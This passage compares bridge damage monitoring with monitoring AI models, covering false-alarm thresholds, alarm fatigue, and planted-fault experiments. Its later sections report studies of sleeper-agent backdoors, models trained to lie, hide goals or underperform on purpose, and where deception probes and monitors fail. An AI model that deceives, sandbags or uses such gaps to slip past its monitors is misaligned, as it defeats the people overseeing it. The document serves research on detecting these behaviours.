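A bridge monitor, by contrast, tests one structure repeatedly. If it runs a test every hour with a false-positive rate of 1%, it raises about 88 false alarms a year (8,760 × 0.01). If the bridge suffers real damage once in 50 years, engineers will respond to about 4,400 false alarms for each case of real damage.

At the same false-positive rate, a monitor that tests less often raises fewer false alarms and so interrupts people less. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which evaluates detectors for industrial plants, calculates that one decision every 30 seconds produces about 29 false alarms a day at a 1% false-positive rate and about three at 0.1%.

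Engineers can also wait for confirmation, because a cracked girder does not repair itself. Suppose the bridge monitor alerts them only after three alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, three consecutive false alarms have a probability of one in a million, so they would occur about once a century. With 90% recall per test, the monitor would still confirm real damage in less than four hours on average. In practice the errors are not independent. A hot afternoon can distort several readings in a row, so false alerts would be more common.

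If each test has a false-positive rate of p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the hourly bridge test, this gives a 21% chance of a false alarm on any given day. If a probe scores every token with a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, a harmless reply of 500 tokens has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. To reduce that chance to 1% per reply, the operator would need a rate of about 1 in 50,000 per token.

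Those figures are too pessimistic when errors cluster, as they probably do in neighbouring tokens. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that without independence the chance of at least one false alarm can lie anywhere between p and np. In Raghav's experiment, the threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless outputs, and the probe scored a median of 23 outputs in episodes where the agent never gave in. If errors had been independent, 69% of those episodes would have had at least one false alarm, but 59% did. Clustering helped a little, but an operator who halted the agent at every alarm would still have stopped most of the harmless episodes.

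An operator should therefore set the threshold based on the unit that an alarm interrupts. If an alarm ends the session, the operator should compare the session's highest score with the highest scores of harmless sessions. A threshold set this way misses many more failures. The threshold Raghav chose per output caught 82% of the leaks, while one strict enough to disturb only about one harmless episode in twenty caught 26%.

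Setting a strict threshold also requires a lot of harmless data. If the operator sets it at the highest score among n harmless sessions, the chance that the true false-positive rate is above α is at most (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 5% and 95% confidence, n must be at least 59, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. One of Gao's tests, on an agent that used a web browser, had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to justify any threshold, so the monitor was left off. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 sessions. A large AI company has that many every hour, but someone would have to establish that they were harmless.

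Even then, the threshold may perform worse on new cases. Gao also tested agents that had read malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave them in 19% to 20%. One probe in this test had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

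### When to act on an alarm

Low precision is not by itself a reason to ignore an alarm. A driver who stops for a warning light that is usually wrong loses a few minutes, while one who ignores it may lose the engine. Let p be the probability of failure given everything known, including the alarm. Let C_f be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the cost of acting when nothing is wrong, and C_m the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_f, because the effort is wasted only if nothing is wrong. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pC_m. Acting is cheaper when pC_m > (1 − p)C_f, which rearranges to

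p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. The simple formula assumes that acting in time prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only part of the loss, C_m should include only that part.

Limongelli and Giordano, in *Value of information from SHM for emergency management*, describe the decision a bridge manager faces after an earthquake. If the bridge stays open, it may collapse under traffic and kill people. Closing it disrupts everyone who depends on it. Suppose that closing a sound bridge until inspectors arrive costs $500,000, and that a collapse would cost $100 million. The manager should then close the bridge if the chance that it would collapse is more than 0.5/(0.5 + 100), or about 0.5%. This policy would be correct even though most closures could turn out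 to be unnecessary.

Suppose that pausing a harmless session costs the AI company $2 in lost work and annoyance, and that missing a harmful one costs $1,000. The company should then pause a session only if the probability of harm exceeds 2/1,002, or about 0.2%. An alarm from the probe raises that probability to only 0.09%, so the company should let the session continue while the language model rereads it. If the language model also flags the session, the probability rises to 45% and the company should pause it. But if a miss costs $10,000, the threshold drops to 0.02%, and the company should pause all 100,000 sessions the probe flags each day without waiting for the language model. This would cost about $200,000 a day in interruptions to innocent users and prevent about $900,000 of harm. The right policy therefore depends on the cost of a miss, C_m, which the company is less likely to know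 than the other numbers.

The formula also requires the probability that a session is harmful. A probe's score is not a probability, so the company first has to find out how often sessions with a given score turn out to be harmful in real use.

### When monitoring is worth its price

The cost threshold determines what to do with a reading. To decide whether to buy the monitor, structural engineers calculate the value of information. *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (2022) does this before anyone installs a sensor, by comparing a structure's expected lifetime costs with and without the monitoring data. Monitoring has value only if some possible reading would change what the manager does.

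Suppose that after the earthquake there is a 2% chance that the bridge is damaged badly enough to collapse under traffic. Without a monitor, leaving it open has an expected cost of $2 million (2% of $100 million). Closing it wastes $500,000 if the bridge is sound, for an expected cost of $490,000 (98% of $500,000), so the manager closes it.

Now add a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. There are two branches:

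- **Alarm (11.6% of the time).** The probability of serious damage rises to 15.5%, and the manager closes the bridge. A sound bridge sets off the alarm 9.8% of the time, which contributes $49,000 to the expected cost.
- **No alarm (88.4% of the time).** The probability falls to 0.23%, below the threshold of 0.5%, and the manager keeps the bridge open. The monitor misses real damage 0.2% of the time, which contributes $200,000.

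The total is $249,000, so the monitor saves $241,000 per earthquake. If such an earthquake comes once in 20 years, the system is worth up to about $12,000 a year to the owner.

The same monitor can also be worthless, depending on how likely damage was beforehand.

| Chance of serious damage before any reading | After an alarm | After no alarm | Best decision | Value of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
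| 0.05% | 0.45% | 0.006% | Keep open either way | None |
| 2% | 15.5% | 0.23% | Close only after an alarm | $241,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% | Close either way | None |

With these costs, the monitor is useful only if the initial chance of damage is between about 0.06% and 4.3%. Below that range, an alarm doesn't raise the chance of damage enough to justify closing the bridge. Above it, the absence of an alarm doesn't lower the chance enough to justify keeping the bridge open. A more accurate monitor would widen the range.

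Besides opening or closing a structure, managers can repair or inspect it. *A decision framework for selecting information-transfer strategies in population-based SHM* (2023) classes repairs as interventions and inspections as observations. A manager should choose the intervention with the best expected outcome, and should pay for an observation if its expected value exceeds its price. A second check on a flagged AI session is also an observation, and is worth running only if its result could change whether the company pauses the session.

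The calculation also assumes that the manager follows it, since even an accurate monitor has no value if nobody heeds it. Glisic, Adriaenssens and Zonta report in *The impact of monitoring on decision making* that bridge managers often decide by experience or common sense, regardless of the instrument readings.

Monitoring can harm the person who pays for it when someone else acts on the results. *Quantifying the benefit of structural health monitoring* (Bolognani, 2018) illustrates this division of roles with Streicker Bridge, a footbridge at Princeton University with fibre-optic sensors. An imaginary owner decides whether to invest in the monitoring, and an imaginary manager decides whether to close the bridge after an incident. Verzobio shows that the monitoring can have negative value for the owner even if the two have the same information and would have agreed on what to do without the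 monitor.

In the earthquake example, suppose the initial chance of damage is 0.05% and the manager considers a collapse five times as bad as the owner does, which lowers the manager's threshold for closing the bridge to 0.1%. Without a monitor, both would leave the bridge open, at an expected cost to the owner of $50,000. After an alarm the chance of damage is 0.45%, so the manager closes the bridge, although the owner would keep it open. With the monitor, the owner's expected cost rises to about $55,000, before paying for the sensors. An AI company that pays for a monitor could have the same problem if its reviewers, who would be blamed for a miss, pause every session the monitor flags.

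Structural engineers have had this theory for years but do not use it routinely. Farrar, Dervilis and Worden still list two of its main uses among their field's open challenges: choosing a threshold that balances false alarms against misses, and showing a monitoring system's return on investment. Farrar and colleagues add that many companies keep such economic analyses private.

### From bridges to AI models

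Bayes' rule, the cost threshold and staged checks apply equally to bridges and AI models, because they require only probabilities and costs. The values of those probabilities and costs differ between the two, and so does how well we know them.

A highway agency that tests 1,000 bridges every hour makes 24,000 decisions a day, while the AI company in the example makes 10 million, even if it scores each session only once. A false-positive rate that is manageable for the agency would therefore give the company more false alarms than it could handle.

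On the other hand, a language model can reread the transcript of an AI session in seconds, whereas a bridge inspector has to travel to the site and may have to close a lane. Human review of AI sessions is much slower. At five minutes per session, people would need about 8,300 hours a day to check every alarm from the probe, but only about 15 hours to check the 181 that remain after the second stage.

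Base rates are harder to know for AI. If the company's estimate is off by a factor of ten, the precision of its two-stage system could be 89% (1 harmful session in 10,000) or 7% (1 in a million). The company can't work out the true rate by counting alarms. A false-positive rate of 1.001% instead of 1% would add 100 false alarms a day, more than the 90 true ones, so a slightly worse probe would look much like a doubling of harmful use. The company would have to examine a sample of sessions closely, including some the probe didn't flag, to find the harmful ones it missed.

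The harm from a missed failure may also stay hidden. A bridge collapse is public, so engineers can use it to revise their estimates of the risk and the harm. If a model deceives a user successfully, perhaps nobody ever finds out. A developer who learns only of the failures that came to light will tend to underestimate the base rate and the total harm, and so will set the alarm threshold too high.

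### Alarm fatigue

These calculations assume that people treat the thousandth alarm of the day like the first. Hospitals have measured whether they do, because bedside monitors produce so many false alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from 77 intensive-care beds. About 380,000 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Nurse researchers examined 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged 89% to be false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

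*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* tested whether useless alarms slow nurses' responses. Researchers filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients in a children's hospital and timed how long a nurse outside the room took to respond to a potentially critical alarm. On the general ward, only 1% of alarms required action. The estimated response time there was 7.7 minutes when the patient's monitor had raised fewer than 30 useless alarms in the previous two hours, 11.5 minutes after 30 to 79, and 15.6 minutes after 80 or more. Intensive-care nurses responded faster but slowed similarly, from 2.8 minutes to 8.5.

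This is consistent with alarm fatigue but doesn't prove it. The sample was too small to adjust for differences in workload or in how ill the patients were. Nurses may also have known, correctly, that a certain child's alarms meant little. Research at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) supports this more reassuring explanation, since nurses there answered the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) also found only a small effect. Three Swedish emergency departments had 396,011 alarms in two months, yet staff typically confirmed the most severe kind within 11 seconds, and an extra 128 alarms an hour slowed them by only one second. These alarms sounded at three levels of severity, so staff could hear which ones mattered. A person reviewing a queue of identical flags from an AI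 monitor would not have that help.

The best remedy for alert fatigue depends on its cause. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 clinicians whose software reminded them about vaccines, tests and other care. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell when reminders were repeated for the same patient. If clinicians were simply getting used to reminders, they would have gradually stopped responding to newly introduced ones, but they did not. This suggests overload rather than habituation, so sending fewer alerts should help more than redesigning them to look new.

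Too many alerts can make people abandon a monitor. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received thousands of statistical alerts a day about disease data. They stopped using the alerts and went through the data by hand, guided by intuition and the news, and missed important events.

If the AI company's staff can check only 1,000 of the probe's 100,000 daily alarms and pick them at random, they will find about one of the 100 harmful sessions, which lowers the effective recall from 90% to about 1%. They would do better to start with the highest scores, which is equivalent to raising the threshold until they can review every alarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that operators choose thresholds by how much they can review rather than by a target for precision.

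## Experiments with deliberate damage

All these calculations start from a monitor's recall, and measuring recall requires a set of known failures. Real failures are too rare to provide one. Farrar adds that many expensive structures are one of a kind, so engineers can't easily learn from damage to similar ones. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that AI researchers also lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. It is harder to tell whether a model's false answer is a lie or a mistake than to cut open a girder and check for a crack. Researchers in both fields therefore plant faults, so that they know what a detector should find.

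### Cutting a girder in New Mexico

In 1993 New Mexico was about to demolish the two bridges that carried Interstate 40 over the Rio Grande in Albuquerque. Each relied on two steel girders, and engineers assumed that losing either one would bring the bridge down. More than 2,500 American bridges from the 1960s and 1970s had a similar design. Before the demolition, researchers from New Mexico State University deliberately damaged one of the bridges. Los Alamos National Laboratory measured the effects and reported them in *Dynamic Characterization and Damage Detection in the I-40 Bridge over the Rio Grande* (1994).

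The girders were I-shaped, with flat flanges along the top and bottom of a vertical web about 10 feet deep. The researchers used a torch to make four successive cuts in the middle of one girder, next to the kind of joint where fatigue cracks usually start. Before the first cut and after each one, a machine shook the bridge and accelerometers recorded how it moved. A bridge vibrates in several patterns at once, called modes, each with its own frequency. The table lists the frequencies of the first three modes in cycles per second.

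| State of the girder | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 2.48 | 2.96 | 3.50 |
| 2-foot cut in the middle of the web | 2.52 | 3.00 | 3.57 |
| Cut extended to the bottom of the web | 2.52 | 2.99 | 3.52 |
| Bottom flange cut halfway through | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.48 |
| Bottom flange cut completely | 2.30 | 2.84 | 3.49 |

After the last cut, only the top flange and the top 4 feet of the web still carried load at the damaged section, yet the frequency of the first mode had fallen by just 7%. By the formula for a mass on a spring, that corresponds to losing about 14% of the stiffness. The three earlier cuts made no clear difference. Two tests on the undamaged bridge, with traffic supplying the vibration, had given first-mode frequencies of 2.39 and 2.52 Hz, and the 2.46 Hz measured after the third cut fell between them. The laboratory judged that a warning at the final stage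 would come "too late to prevent a catastrophic failure".

The frequencies rose slightly after the early cuts, although a cut should lower them. Accelerometers and a separate microwave instrument both recorded the rise, so faulty sensors were not the cause. The laboratory suspected changes in the load on the deck, where contractors parked their vehicles, or the demolition work at the other end of the bridge. The frequency of the third mode barely changed even after the last cut, because the girder hardly bends at the cut in that mode.

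*Vibration testing of the I-40 bridge* (1994) gives a second purpose for the experiment, to provide data that other researchers could use to develop better methods. Some of those methods found the damage much earlier. *Comparison of Damage Identification Algorithms on Experimental Modal Data from a Bridge* (Jauregui and Farrar, 1996) compared five that use the shape of each vibration mode, meaning how far each point along the bridge moves in that mode. A cut makes the girder bend more sharply at that spot. All five located the damage after the last cut. The damage index method located it after every cut, including the first, which had reduced the girder's resistance to bending there by only 0.15%.

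The result is impressive, but the analysts already knew where the cut was. The damage index method flags any segment whose index is at least two standard deviations from the average. If the indices of an undamaged girder followed a normal distribution, several of its 160 segments would be that far out by chance, so the method might well have flagged damage that didn't exist.

Farrar, Cornwell and colleagues (2000), in *Structural Health Monitoring Studies of the Alamosa Canyon and I-40 Bridges*, reanalysed the data and drew a more cautious conclusion. They estimated how far each point of the bridge would move under a fixed load. This flexibility changed by a statistically significant amount after every cut, but before the last cut the significant changes appeared all along the bridge rather than at the damage. An engineer could have concluded that something had changed, but not that the girder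 was cracked. They suggested first comparing several sets of measurements from the undamaged bridge to establish how large a change appears when nothing is wrong.

### Sawing wires in Brandenburg

The Altstadtbrücke in Brandenburg, Germany, was a concrete bridge held in compression by stretched steel wires. Each of its ten girders contained 392 wires in a single duct, and the steel was a type prone to cracking from corrosion. Pirskawetz and Schmidt (2023), in *Detection of wire breaks in prestressed concrete bridges by Acoustic Emission analysis*, explain that such wires can keep snapping until the bridge fails, without the concrete first cracking or sagging. An inspection in 2019 found fast-growing cracks in some girders, and the authorities closed the bridge. Before they blew it up in 2021, researchers sawed through about two thirds of the wires in two of the girders.

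A snapping wire sends a burst of sound through the concrete. Acoustic sensors attached to the girders recorded these bursts, and the differences in arrival time between sensors showed where each burst came from. In trials with hammer blows, the calculated position was usually within half a metre of the true one. Cameras also tracked a painted pattern on the side of a girder to measure how the surface deformed.

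Pirskawetz and Schmidt report that the acoustic system detected every wire the saw cut. They also used the system to count the cuts, so this claim rests partly on the system's own count. Surface cracks appeared only after about 125 wires had broken, roughly a third of the total, so an inspector looking for cracks would have had no sign of the earlier breaks. The cracks then widened almost in proportion to the number of broken wires.

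Because there was no traffic on the bridge, the researchers could set a lower detection threshold than in ordinary monitoring. In the girder that was still fairly sound, every wire break gave a signal with at least 2.2 times the energy of a hammer blow. In the other girder, which was already badly damaged, a few breaks gave weaker signals than the hammer, possibly because those wires had lost tension near older breaks. A threshold chosen on a sound girder might therefore miss more breaks in a corroded one, where engineers most need to detect them.

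At Brandenburg, the sensors also recorded 111 wires breaking on their own between June 2020 and May 2021, especially when a sunny day followed a cold night. Many of these breaks were in the severely cracked girder, while the sounder girder had few breaks and no significant cracks. This agreement is some evidence that the method detects breaks caused by corrosion as well as by saw cuts. It doesn't show how many natural breaks the sensors missed, and they could not have recorded any from before they were installed.

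### Planting faults in language models

AI researchers plant faults by training them into model organisms or by instructing an ordinary model to misbehave. An early test of probes on trained-in faults used "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

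In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic describes a mass-mean probe trained on only two texts. Each contained the question of whether the model was a helpful AI, answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text contained the trigger or any code, yet the probe separated the prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. The probe used only the last token of the prompt, so its result was available before the model began to respond.

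Anthropic checked whether the probe's easy success was misleading. On the same base model without the sleeper training, the probe could not separate triggered from untriggered questions. The researchers also tried 1,000 random sets of weights in place of the probe's own. Most performed poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. A random set could do this well because the planted signal was so large. In the middle layers, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was sometimes the largest source of variation in the activations. Anthropic warns that the training used to plant the trigger may have created this signal, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

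Instructing a model to lie takes less work than retraining it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a probe on a model completing simple factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the alarm threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe judges a reply by the average score of its tokens. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from the scores of whole replies, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

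A probe with 73% recall at a 1% false-positive rate is still useful, since an alarm multiplies the odds of deception by 73. But AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it could not have revealed the mistake.

### Two tests of the same organisms

Cooney and colleagues also asked whether earlier model organisms had been lying at all. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence by reflex. In seven published families of organisms, they found limited evidence that the models believed something other than what they said. In another published test, which pressured a model to give wrong answers about hazardous science, an automated check disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the supposed lies, so some of them may have been true.

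They therefore built 13 organisms of seven types that mention a hidden fact in their chain of thought and deny it in their answers. One type assumes that the user is a woman. It used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentence about going to a bakery into French, but denied having any information when the user asked about their own gender. The table compares three detectors on these organisms and on ordinary models instructed to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest replies that raise no alarm, so guessing scores 0.5.

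| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe read while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on the probabilities of yes and no to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The choice of threshold again explains part of the fall. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still tended to score lies above honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.75, but at a threshold set on ordinary text it did barely better than guessing. A language model that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden fact.

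To find out what else had gone wrong, Cooney and colleagues put the secret about the user's gender in an ordinary model's instructions instead of training it in. The Goldowsky-Dill probe also did no better than chance on this version, so it failed on this kind of lie with either method. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that training had made the same lie harder for it to detect. The way a fault is introduced into a model can therefore affect how easy it is to detect, even if the behaviour is the same.

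Four months later, in October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on the same seven types of organism and one of their own, and got much better results. Their largest probe had an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight, 81% and 83% on the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 63% on the one that deliberately does badly at mathematics. They used a larger probe and far more training data than earlier researchers. Each group selected its own transcripts, so the comparison with the earlier figures is rough.

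The size of the probe may not explain much of the improvement. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This simple measure had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the large probe. Larger probes seemed more useful on coding agents instructed to carry out a secret task. With one large model, when both methods had a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a language model that read the agent's actions.

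Cooney and colleagues found that organisms like the mathematics organism reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions, yet the probe barely detected the lie when this one denied doing so. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe is working and that the model doesn't connect the question with its own behaviour. When they put an example of that behaviour in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 93%. They may well be right, but researchers who attribute every detector failure to the organism will not discover when a detector is bad.

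Their own organism recommends renting computer chips from a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only if its instructions say that the user is an enterprise customer. When it denied having this goal to an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. When it denied the goal to a free user, the probe flagged 2% of the denials, no better than chance. The weights were the same in both cases. The probe did not respond to an inactive goal, much as the third mode of the I-40 bridge did not respond to a cut where the girder hardly bent. An auditor who tests a model under the wrong conditions could therefore get a clean result even with a good probe.

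### From planted faults to natural ones

Saw cuts are an imperfect substitute for corrosion. The I-40 researchers made their cuts within days of measuring the undamaged girder, so they had a recent baseline. Corrosion takes years and also changes the surrounding material. Samples of the Brandenburg wires had lost a third of their nominal strength and become brittle. Model organisms have a similar weakness. Cooney and colleagues made theirs by instructing a model to behave in a certain way, recording the results, and training the model on edited transcripts with the instruction removed. They warn that the trained behaviour probably still resembles instructed behaviour, and that lying that emerges in normal training could look different inside the model. They also didn't train any organism to evade the detectors.

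Planted lies are probably also easier to detect than natural ones because researchers can prove that a model organism is lying only if they first detect the lie by some other method, such as reading its chain of thought. The test therefore excludes lies that no other method can detect. Smith and colleagues consider the proposed workarounds for such problems valuable but not sufficient alone.

With a planted fault, researchers at least know the truth, or something close to it. The I-40 researchers knew when they had cut the girder, so they could establish that the frequencies had given no useful warning of the first three cuts. On a bridge with natural cracks, the same steady readings might have been taken as evidence that the bridge was sound. A monitor's failure on a planted fault is also more informative than a success. If it can't detect a large cut soon after engineers have measured the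 undamaged bridge, it is unlikely to detect a small crack on a busy road. A success shows only that the monitor can find that sort of fault, planted in that way.

To show that success on planted faults carries over to natural ones, researchers would have to choose a detector and its threshold using only planted faults, apply them to natural faults, and find out independently which faults are present. At a bridge like Brandenburg's, engineers could open the girders during demolition and count the broken wires, including in places where the sensors had recorded no breaks. For AI, researchers could first check that a detector works equally well on models instructed to lie and models trained to lie in several different ways, since a detector that depends on how the lies were planted is unlikely to work on natural ones.

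Hollinsworth and colleagues have come closest so far to a test on natural lies, with an experiment on political censorship. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and the researchers had done nothing to cause this. They collected answers to 90 such questions and had a language model from another developer judge which were false. Probes trained on other kinds of falsehood separated deceptive from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest.

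This is encouraging, but the researchers used only answers that the judge rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, and in real use a detector would also have to classify doubtful ones. The false answers may also share a style, such as the wording of official statements, and a probe could detect the style instead of the lie. A harder test would match true and false answers for style and include doubtful cases. Developers could also replay sessions in which an agent was later found to have misled its users, along with many ordinary sessions, and count how many of the misleading ones the probe flags at a threshold fixed in advance.

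## Experiments on predicting failure before it happens

Most of the probes that caught planted lies detected them while the model was lying or afterwards, but an operator would rather know beforehand. Structural engineers have forecast the growth of fatigue cracks since the 1960s, and their method is a good standard for judging attempts to forecast an AI model's behavior.

### From a measured crack to a remaining life

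A fatigue crack grows slightly each time the load on a part rises and falls. The engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues found that the growth per cycle follows a power law, which engineers now call the Paris law:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here a is the length of the crack and N is the number of load cycles, so da/dN is the growth per cycle. ΔK measures how strongly each cycle pulls at the crack's tip. C and m are constants that laboratories determine by growing cracks in samples of the same metal, and m is about 3 for structural steel. The pull at the tip depends on the length of the crack:

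ΔK = YΔσ√(πa)

where Δσ is the range of stress in each cycle and Y is a correction for the shape of the part. A longer crack therefore grows faster. If m were exactly 2, growth would be proportional to length, which gives the exponential curve that Molent and colleagues found in the Hornet's bulkheads.

To calculate the remaining life, the engineer adds up the cycles it takes to grow the crack from its measured length, a₀, to the length at which the part breaks, a_c. If m is 3 and Y is constant, the total is

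N = 2(1/√a₀ − 1/√a_c) / (C(YΔσ√π)³)

Suppose an inspector finds a 2 mm crack in a steel girder that would break when the crack reached 50 mm, and each heavy truck causes a stress range of 60 megapascals. With Y = 1 and C = 5 × 10⁻¹² (for lengths in metres and stresses in megapascals), the girder can take about 5.9 million more trucks, or 8.1 years of traffic at 2,000 trucks a day. The crack would stay shorter than 10 mm for the first 5.6 years.

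The estimate is sensitive to the crack length and stresses used. The girder has 5.2 years left if the crack was really 4 mm long, or 6.1 years if the stresses are 10% higher than assumed. Engineers can correct the estimate by measuring the crack again after a year or two and repeating the calculation.

This forecast specifies an event and a date, and an engineer can compare it with a cruder guess, such as the average life of similar girders. Each AI experiment can be judged the same way, by what it predicts, how far ahead, and whether it does better than a simpler method.

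### Forecasts before the first word

The earliest point at which a particular response can be forecast is after the model has read the prompt but before it has written anything. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt. The probes predicted what the model would do after reasoning in writing, for example whether it would answer a question or decline it.

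A probe made a forecast only if its score passed a threshold. Ashok and May set the threshold at the lowest score above which 90% of the probe's forecasts were right on prompts kept out of the training data. The idea comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to bound future ones. The bound holds only if new prompts are like the ones used to set the threshold.

The probes made forecasts for 83% of prompts when the model had instructions to refuse malicious requests, and for 44% and 15% of prompts in two datasets of questions that might be unanswerable. In all three cases, more than 90% of the forecasts were right. The probes did worse at forecasting whether the model would break the required JSON format. They made forecasts for at least 8% of prompts in two datasets and none in a third, and accuracy fell as low as 84%, below the target. They could not forecast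 whether an answer would be correct, as one would expect if honest mistakes leave no trace in the model's internal signals.

A probe can be accurate on selected cases without warning of any failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies will break the format, and a probe makes forecasts for 400 of the prompts, always predicting that the format will be fine. If 380 of those forecasts are correct, the probe is 95% accurate but has warned of none of the 50 failures. An operator would also need to know its recall, the share of failures it predicts.

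Still, the results suggest that how a response will end is often largely settled before the model starts writing it. On 27 classification datasets, Ashok and May used the probe's forecast in place of the model's reasoning whenever the score was high enough. This reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) takes a more general approach. It trains networks to forecast the average activations of an answer from the activations on the prompt, so that a developer could apply any existing probe to an answer the model hasn't written yet. The training data came from 500,000 prompts to Qwen3.5-9B, with four sampled answers to each.

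They measured success by R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always guessing the overall average. Their most accurate type of network scored 0.87 on new prompts from the same collection of chats, and 0.73 on a catalogue of prompts that draw odd behaviour from models, which it had not seen in training. They then added some of that catalogue to the training data and applied probes for misbehaviour, such as deception and encouraging self-harm, to the forecast activations. The probes predicted misbehaviour on the remaining prompts better than predictors trained directly on the prompt's activations, although some gains were small.

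A high R² doesn't show that the method can detect faults peculiar to one model. With a smaller training set, activations from an older model, Qwen2.5, forecast the answers of Google's Gemma 4 with an R² of 0.82, compared with 0.85 for Gemma's own activations. Qwen2.5 has no access to Gemma's internals, so most of what the method forecasts must follow from the prompt itself, probably things like the topic and language of the answer. Detecting faults peculiar to one model requires information that a different model can't supply, and these forecasts seem to contain little of it.

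Like any forecast made before sampling begins, these can identify risky prompts but not which of the sampled answers will go wrong.

### Forecasts during the reasoning

As a model reasons, more of the outcome is settled and a monitor has more to read. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open models that had lost some of their safety training when developers trained them to reason about mathematics and science. Such a model might write that a harmful request is illegal and then fulfil it. The task was to predict from the chain of thought whether the final answer would be safe.

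One study compared a linear probe on the activations with several monitors that read the text. It measured each by its F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. On one set of harmful requests, the probe scored 69%. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 52%, and a text classifier trained for the task scored 44%. Random guessing in proportion to the share of safe answers would have scored 27%.

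Seven graduate students in computer science also tried the task on 60 examples. The probe outperformed them after training on only 100 examples. Students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not. Interviews suggested they had picked up on irrelevant cues, such as the length of the reasoning.

The probe's lead depends on the measure. On two other models, it still had the highest F1 score, but a classifier for harmful text matched or beat it on precision averaged over all thresholds (61% to the probe's 54% on one model). Because safe answers were rarer, F1 here measures how well a monitor finds them, whereas an alarm has to find unsafe answers.

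Chan and colleagues tested how early the probe could predict the outcome by giving it only the first part of the reasoning. When it was given 30 to 40 sentences and predicted the outcome 50 sentences later, its F1 score was between 50% and 60%. With five sentences or fewer, the score fell to between 35% and 40%. In a second test, they varied the share of the reasoning that the probe received. The score rose steadily from about 50% at the start of the reasoning to between 75% and 80% at the end, and they judge that a monitor needs about half of the reasoning to be reliable.

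The label in such an experiment is a single outcome, although the same reasoning might have led to a different one. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) instead measured how likely a behaviour was at each point in a response. They cut each response off after every sentence, had the model complete it about ten times from there, and counted how many completions showed the behaviour. If seven of ten complied with a harmful request, the label for that sentence was 70%.

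Small differences in wording could greatly change the outcome. In one example, the model complied 70% of the time after opening with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time after "Alright, so I need to". Across four models and six kinds of behaviour, 23% to 88% of prompts led to more than one outcome in ten tries.

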